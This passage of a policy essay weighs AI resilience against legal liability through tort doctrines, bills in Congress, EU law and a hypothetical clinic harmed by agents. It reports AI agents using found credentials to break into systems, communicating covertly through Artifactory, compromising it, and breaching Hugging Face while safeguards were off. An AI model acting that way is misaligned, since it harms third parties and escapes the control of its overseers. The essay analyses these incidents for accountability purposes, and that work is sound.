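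The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains why a better model may not be enough for the defender. A model that predicts protein behaviour very well may still fail to find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker model. People can understand a disease for decades without being able to cure it, whereas they can usually repair a software flaw once they fully understand it.

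However, attackers also have to work with physical materials, which seems much harder than reading instructions and may be the best protection people have at present. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

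The result is reassuring about those models and those people, but when few people succeed, a trial of this size could miss even a doubling of the success rate. If 6% of novices could complete the tasks without AI and the 153 people were split into two equal groups, AI would have to raise the success rate to about 21% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

The models are also well over a year old, and the best models can now finish much longer software tasks. This improvement is a good reason not to treat the null result as current, although it doesn't prove that a model can teach laboratory skills. The trial also didn't include trained biologists, who already have the skills that novices lack and might gain more from an AI's advice.

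An attack could start before anyone has a treatment, so the most useful biological defences are those that work against diseases nobody has seen. Clean indoor air, which Buterin advocates, and stockpiled masks can protect people before anyone identifies the pathogen, so they don't depend on developing a remedy quickly. But somebody has to pay for them and put them in place years in advance.

### Who did the defending

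In the PHP episode, particular groups did most of this work, rather than society as a whole. Private companies found the flaws, a small group of maintainers led work on the fixes, and web hosts installed them for many of their customers. The US government added the flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October and gave federal agencies until 29 October to install the fixes. It couldn't set such a deadline for a dentist with a ten-year-old website, who may not know that the site uses PHP.

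The owners of the 24 firewalls had less control than the dentist. A firewall's owner usually can't update individual parts of its software and has to wait for the manufacturer to supply a new version. The manufacturer therefore decides how soon the defence arrives, even though the owner bears most of the damage.

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic decided who could defend themselves early. It had good reasons to start with companies whose software billions of people use, since one repair by Apple or Google protects far more people than one repair by a school. But most organisations that lag in security can benefit only if their suppliers fix the software and they install the update. In a later announcement, Anthropic says it wants to give defenders wider access to better models and to shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them and deploying the patches.

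Maintainers were worst off in both cases. Companies with enormous computing budgets can produce reports much faster than a few, often unpaid, maintainers can check them. AI can also write patches, but a maintainer still has to make sure that a patch doesn't break the millions of programs that depend on the code. Funding such as the OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants might do more good if it paid for this checking rather than for finding more bugs.

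### Where the resilience argument holds

The argument is strongest for software that a large company runs or updates automatically, because one competent team can repair millions of systems within hours. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result has a reasonable chance of applying there. The argument is much weaker for old devices, abandoned websites and small organisations, where a fix may go uninstalled for years. For engineered pathogens it mostly fails at present, except for defences already in place before an outbreak. Until those defences exist, holding back the most dangerous biological capabilities remains important, which supports position one.

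Position three has only limited support. Calif and Wiz found the same flaw separately, so having several capable parties helped. But if two defenders could each find it, an attacker probably could too.

The overlap between two teams' findings could show what share of a program's flaws defenders have found. Suppose team A finds 100 flaws, team B finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. Team A has found half of team B's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws in the program. That is the most dangerous point in the model. If the overlap rose towards 99%, further searching would clearly favour defenders who install their fixes. But teams that use similar AI models would tend to find the same flaws and overestimate their progress, so the comparison needs AI models from different developers.

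Companies would also have to publish how long fixes take to reach 50% and 95% of the systems that need them. Web hosts and device manufacturers already hold much of this information. Separate figures for hospitals, schools and small businesses would matter more than the average, because attackers can target whichever group is slowest to install fixes.

For biology, researchers should repeat the novice trial with current models, more participants, and a group of trained biologists. They should also test the defenders. A government could announce an imaginary pathogen without warning and measure how many days pass before laboratories have a working test, hospitals have enough masks, and a factory is ready to make a vaccine.

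## Can the law still find someone to answer for the harm?

Some attacks will get past even good defences, and the victims will want compensation. Courts were dividing blame among several parties long before AI, but critics who hold position five expect these victims to go uncompensated, because every party will blame another. This section looks at how courts would handle harm done by agents.

### A clinic with four possible defendants

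Suppose a wholesaler pays an office-services company to collect unpaid bills from its customers. The company uses two AI agents. One runs on developer A's model and plans the work, and the other runs on developer B's model and carries it out. The wholesaler asks why a clinic hasn't paid, and A's agent asks B's agent for the clinic's payment records. B's agent finds a password on a public website, logs in to the clinic's computers and accidentally deletes its appointments. The clinic closes for two days and loses $400,000.

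OpenAI (2026) found that its agents had used publicly exposed credentials to enter accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face attack.

The clinic has no contract with any of the four companies, so it would rely mainly on tort law, which covers wrongs between strangers. The table shows roughly how the clinic might proceed in an American court.

| Defendant | Best argument | Likely defence |
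|---|---|---|
| Office company | It gave agents internet access and nobody approved their logins | It relied on the developers' safety claims |
| Developer B | Its tests showed that the model used passwords it found, and it sold the model without a fix or a warning | The office company removed or ignored safeguards |
| Developer A | Its agent gave a careless instruction | Asking for records is harmless |
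| Wholesaler | It chose a careless contractor | It asked an ordinary question |

Most of these arguments depend on negligence. The clinic would have to show that a company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the loss. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness, but the law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks courts are unlikely to impose it on the makers of a technology they see as useful. Proving negligence is harder while nobody has settled what reasonable AI safety practice is.

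Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that a court doesn't always need to look inside the model. If a self-driving car runs a red light, the court can infer fault from that alone. It could probably do the same if an agent logs in with a stranger's password. But the clinic would still have to connect the fault to a particular company.

American courts have a partial answer to that problem. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and one of them hit a third man in the eye. The injured man couldn't tell whose shot it was, so the California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that his shot hadn't caused the injury. A court might shift the burden of proof to A and B in the same way if both had been careless and only their private logs showed which agent had used the password. The rule wouldn't help if one of them had been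 careful.

The clinic would also bear the loss itself if every company took reasonable care and the agent broke in anyway. Herbosch, in *Liability for AI Agents*, observes that AI systems produce outcomes their developers and deployers can't fully anticipate. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

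Product liability could fill that gap, because a manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product even if it was careful. But the clinic would often have to show that B could have used a safer design, such as a model that asks before using a password it has found. It would also have to persuade the court that a model is a product. Even then, American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in tort, and they disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

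Under agency law, an employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee does on the job. This rule doesn't cover AI systems, because a legal agent has to be a person or an organisation, and the standard American summary of agency law treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. The clinic could still argue that the office company used a tool to break in and is responsible for the harm, much as the Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot. The wholesaler probably wouldn't have to pay, since customers aren't usually liable for an independent contractor's wrongs.

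### Collecting the money

Suppose the clinic wins, and the jury assigns 50% of the fault to the office company, 30% to B and 20% to A. The office company is nearly bankrupt and can pay only $20,000 of its $200,000 share. If each company owes only its own share, the clinic gets $20,000 + $120,000 + $80,000, or $220,000. Under joint and several liability, the clinic can collect the missing $180,000 from A and B, which may then try to recover that money from the office company.

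This rule removes part of the problem of many hands, because the victim can be paid in full if one solvent defendant is liable. It also gives developers a reason to find out who is using their models and for what, although the developer of an open-weight model can do little about either. But some states have abolished the rule or limited it to defendants with a large share of the fault, so the clinic's chances would depend on where it sued.

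Even a rich developer can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, that AI harms will probably be fairly traceable, but that existing tort law doesn't do enough to deter very large ones. He has proposed using punitive damages in smaller cases to make companies pay for the larger risks they took. Suppose an escape does $2 million of damage, and one such escape in 10,000 would cause a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost is $100 million per escape, and a court could add that sum to the damages. But no one knows the real probability, and courts normally reserve punitive damages for conduct worse than carelessness.

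Hacking law is a weaker tool for now because the main US statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts on its own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In the same article, Weil warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law."

### The cases so far

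The leading chatbot case is *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a Florida mother sued over her teenage son's death. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites it as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products, because the judge let a product liability claim against the developer proceed. The judge also let claims against Google proceed, although Google didn't run the chatbot. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or how the two companies should share the blame.

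By August 2026, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance, according to Axios. Patients have also sued health insurers, claiming that AI systems wrongly denied them care. These cases show that the law can usually find a defendant when one company's product harms its own user. They are much weaker evidence about the clinic, which never used either model. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who pays when an agent goes rogue, or how careful its developer has to be.

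The government can act without waiting for a victim to sue. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs models.

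The FTC is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators in September that this power and state tort law could both make AI companies accountable in civil courts (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). The FTC's power may also give some force to voluntary promises. On 29 September, AI executives signed a White House document saying that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely. President Trump called it "morally binding", which normally means that nobody can enforce it. But a company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it may have deceived its customers.

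### Proposals in Congress

The Trump administration has presented liability as an alternative to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. That position is weaker if existing law leaves gaps as large as Weil and Ohm think. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to the law so that companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

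Members of Congress have several proposals for closing the gaps. None is law.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers who misuse or alter a system | A defective AI system causes harm |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | An agent hacks a computer, and its developer lacked reasonable safeguards or its operator was reckless |
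| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers | An agent causes harm, even if the developer took reasonable care |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developers | A model takes unintended actions against third parties |

Under the AI LEAD Act, the oldest of the bills, a deployer could ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer was available and able to pay, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). That would steer claims towards the party that built the model. It could also let the office company leave the clinic's case early, even though the company's lack of approvals was the most obvious mistake. Barnes & Thornburg also describes a more recent Senate bill that would instead make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable if both contributed to the harm.

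Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the hacking statute. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that a developer could face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Murphy said executives might go to prison. Holding developers liable for what they should have known would largely solve the problem of intent, but the clinic would still have to show what B's safeguards lacked.

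Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help the clinic more, because the clinic wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Ohm also recommends strict liability, but only for serious injuries and deaths connected with an AI cyberattack, according to *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse). His version wouldn't cover the clinic, which lost only money and data.

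The SAFE AI Act covers the clinic's situation most directly, since B's agent did something nobody intended to a party outside the sale. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other broad bills. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would add evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

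Approval could weaken liability if a developer could tell a court that the government had already judged its model safe. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2008, makers of medical devices that passed the strictest federal review have been immune from many state lawsuits. None of the three AI bills would override stronger state laws, which makes the same result less likely, but a final law might override them.

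### Europe without its liability directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The directive would have helped victims prove their claims. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, in some cases, presumed that the company's fault had caused what the system did.

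Victims now have to rely more on a separate directive on product liability, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. They don't have to prove carelessness, and a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If several companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it. The directive is better for victims than American law in these respects.

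But it compensates only people, not companies, and mainly for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. If the clinic were in France, a patient whose health suffered from a missed appointment might have a claim, but the clinic would have to rely on French fault law. Clinics elsewhere in the European Union would face different national rules.

The directive also does not cover a model that its developer never put on the market, like the prototype that did most of the damage to Hugging Face. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm during testing. One of her guests, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for a new European approach.

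### What developers want for themselves

If the companies that ask society to become resilient also asked for immunity, that would be strong evidence for position five. OpenAI has come close to doing both. In February 2026 Altman called resilience a core safety strategy. In April, Wired reported that OpenAI was supporting an Illinois bill to protect frontier developers from liability for the worst harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A developer would be protected if it had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI argued that the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology, and would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed the bill.

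Under such a law, a victim would have to prove recklessness for a disaster but only negligence for a minor accident. That is backwards if liability is meant to prevent disasters. OpenAI's wish for one set of national rules is reasonable, but a national rule could just as well make developers pay.

Altman also told a Senate hearing in 2025 that OpenAI wanted to give adults a lot of freedom and "to trust them to be responsible with the tool". Maitra and colleagues read this as shifting the blame to users. His argument has some force when a user deliberately misuses a chatbot, but none for the clinic, which made no choice of its own.

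A bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis is more defensible. According to PYMNTS, it would give developers immunity only when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use their products, and only if the developers publish a model card (a description of the model) and key design specifications. A patient could still sue the doctor. This makes sense if doctors can judge a model from its published description, but a dangerous fault may appear only when two companies' products work together, as with the prescription program in position five.

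Anthropic's record is mixed too. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill the company had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. The plan Amodei published the following month was considerably tougher. Hawley accuses AI executives in general of admitting that their product is out of control and then saying "we're not responsible for it" while asking for an antitrust exemption.

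Supporting resilience doesn't require supporting immunity, however. Buterin, for example, wants both stronger defences and wider liability.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as responsible. It says its security team had noticed the activity independently. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the companies at first described materially different routes into the system. Published counts of the agents also vary, from 700 in LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* to about 1,200 in 葉's report.

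The companies then investigated largely by themselves. Hugging Face produced a 23-page report with OpenAI's help, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check what its models had done on both companies' networks, and METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. OpenAI also published its own technical report. The public learned far more than it usually does about a company's failed test, but OpenAI chose the outside investigators.

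OpenAI's technical report would help a lawyer suing the company. In May, OpenAI's agents had used Artifactory, a package-management program, to communicate in unexpected ways. In early July, before the attack, they had compromised the program and caused an outage. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards for the tests, and it concludes that the guardrails it uses in production would have recognised the attack as unsafe. A victim could argue that OpenAI had been warned and did not use a precaution it already had.

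A company can be negligent for missing what a careful company would have noticed, so OpenAI may not be able to defend itself by saying it didn't understand the warning. Anderson writes that OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without detecting it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", which matters for a charge of hacking but wouldn't defeat a claim of negligence.

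Hugging Face did the first repairs at its own expense. Commercial frontier models refused to analyse the attack commands, so its staff used an open-weight model. OpenAI later helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions on security work. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue wanted a response that included $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI's July announcements describe its help but mention no compensation.

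In one respect this was an easy case for accountability. OpenAI built both models, ran them and set the task, so it filled all four roles in the clinic example. Although the flaw was in another company's product, Artifactory, the public learned within a week whose agents were responsible. That didn't settle who would pay. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents, so it may still face legal action. A lawsuit by Hugging Face would set a valuable precedent, but the company has reasons to stay on good terms with a partner whose models it uses for defence.

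### Whether shared defences have replaced developers' duties

After July, Congress took up shared defences and demands on developers at the same time, which suggests that work on the first did not crowd out the second. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a House bill that would set standards for identifying agents and whoever is behind them, and a Senate bill that would have independent bodies vet companies that sell agents. The stronger liability bills followed within weeks. In a September letter organised by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for mandatory safety standards and independent audits.

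The White House has moved in the same direction. On 9 October its new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, but didn't specify the penalty for not complying. It has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval system as a formal version of what the administration already does.

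However, few of these duties are enforceable yet. The identification standards would be voluntary for most organisations, and the bills may never pass. A government can also ease the pressure on itself by announcing a deadline and then doing little when companies miss it. Meanwhile, victims have to prove their cases under laws written for human hackers and ordinary products.

On balance, shared defences have so far added to the demands on developers without replacing them. The weaker version of position five still has good support, since those demands have grown much faster than anyone's ability to enforce them. Enforcement seems to lag mainly because the law is old and Congress is slow, rather than because of spending on resilience. Victims would face the same legal gaps without that spending.

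### Rulings and reports that would help

A judgment in a case like the clinic's would be the best test of position five. The case would have to involve agents from at least two developers and a victim who had used neither, and the court would have to explain how it divided the fault. A settlement would pay the victim, but other companies would learn little from it. Several such judgments would be better than one, since courts in states that keep joint and several liability may reach different results from courts in states that have abolished it.

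Published investigations would help even if nobody sued. Air crash investigators work for a public body that the airline doesn't choose, and they publish their findings whether or not anyone is liable. An AI equivalent could start with incidents that companies have already admitted. LawAI lists break-ins by OpenAI's agents at an Australian government portal, four cases of unauthorised access by Claude models during testing, and Gemini's hacks of three companies in May. For each, investigators could publish what the developer knew beforehand, which precaution would have stopped the agents, who was responsible for taking it, and how much of the victim's loss somebody else paid.
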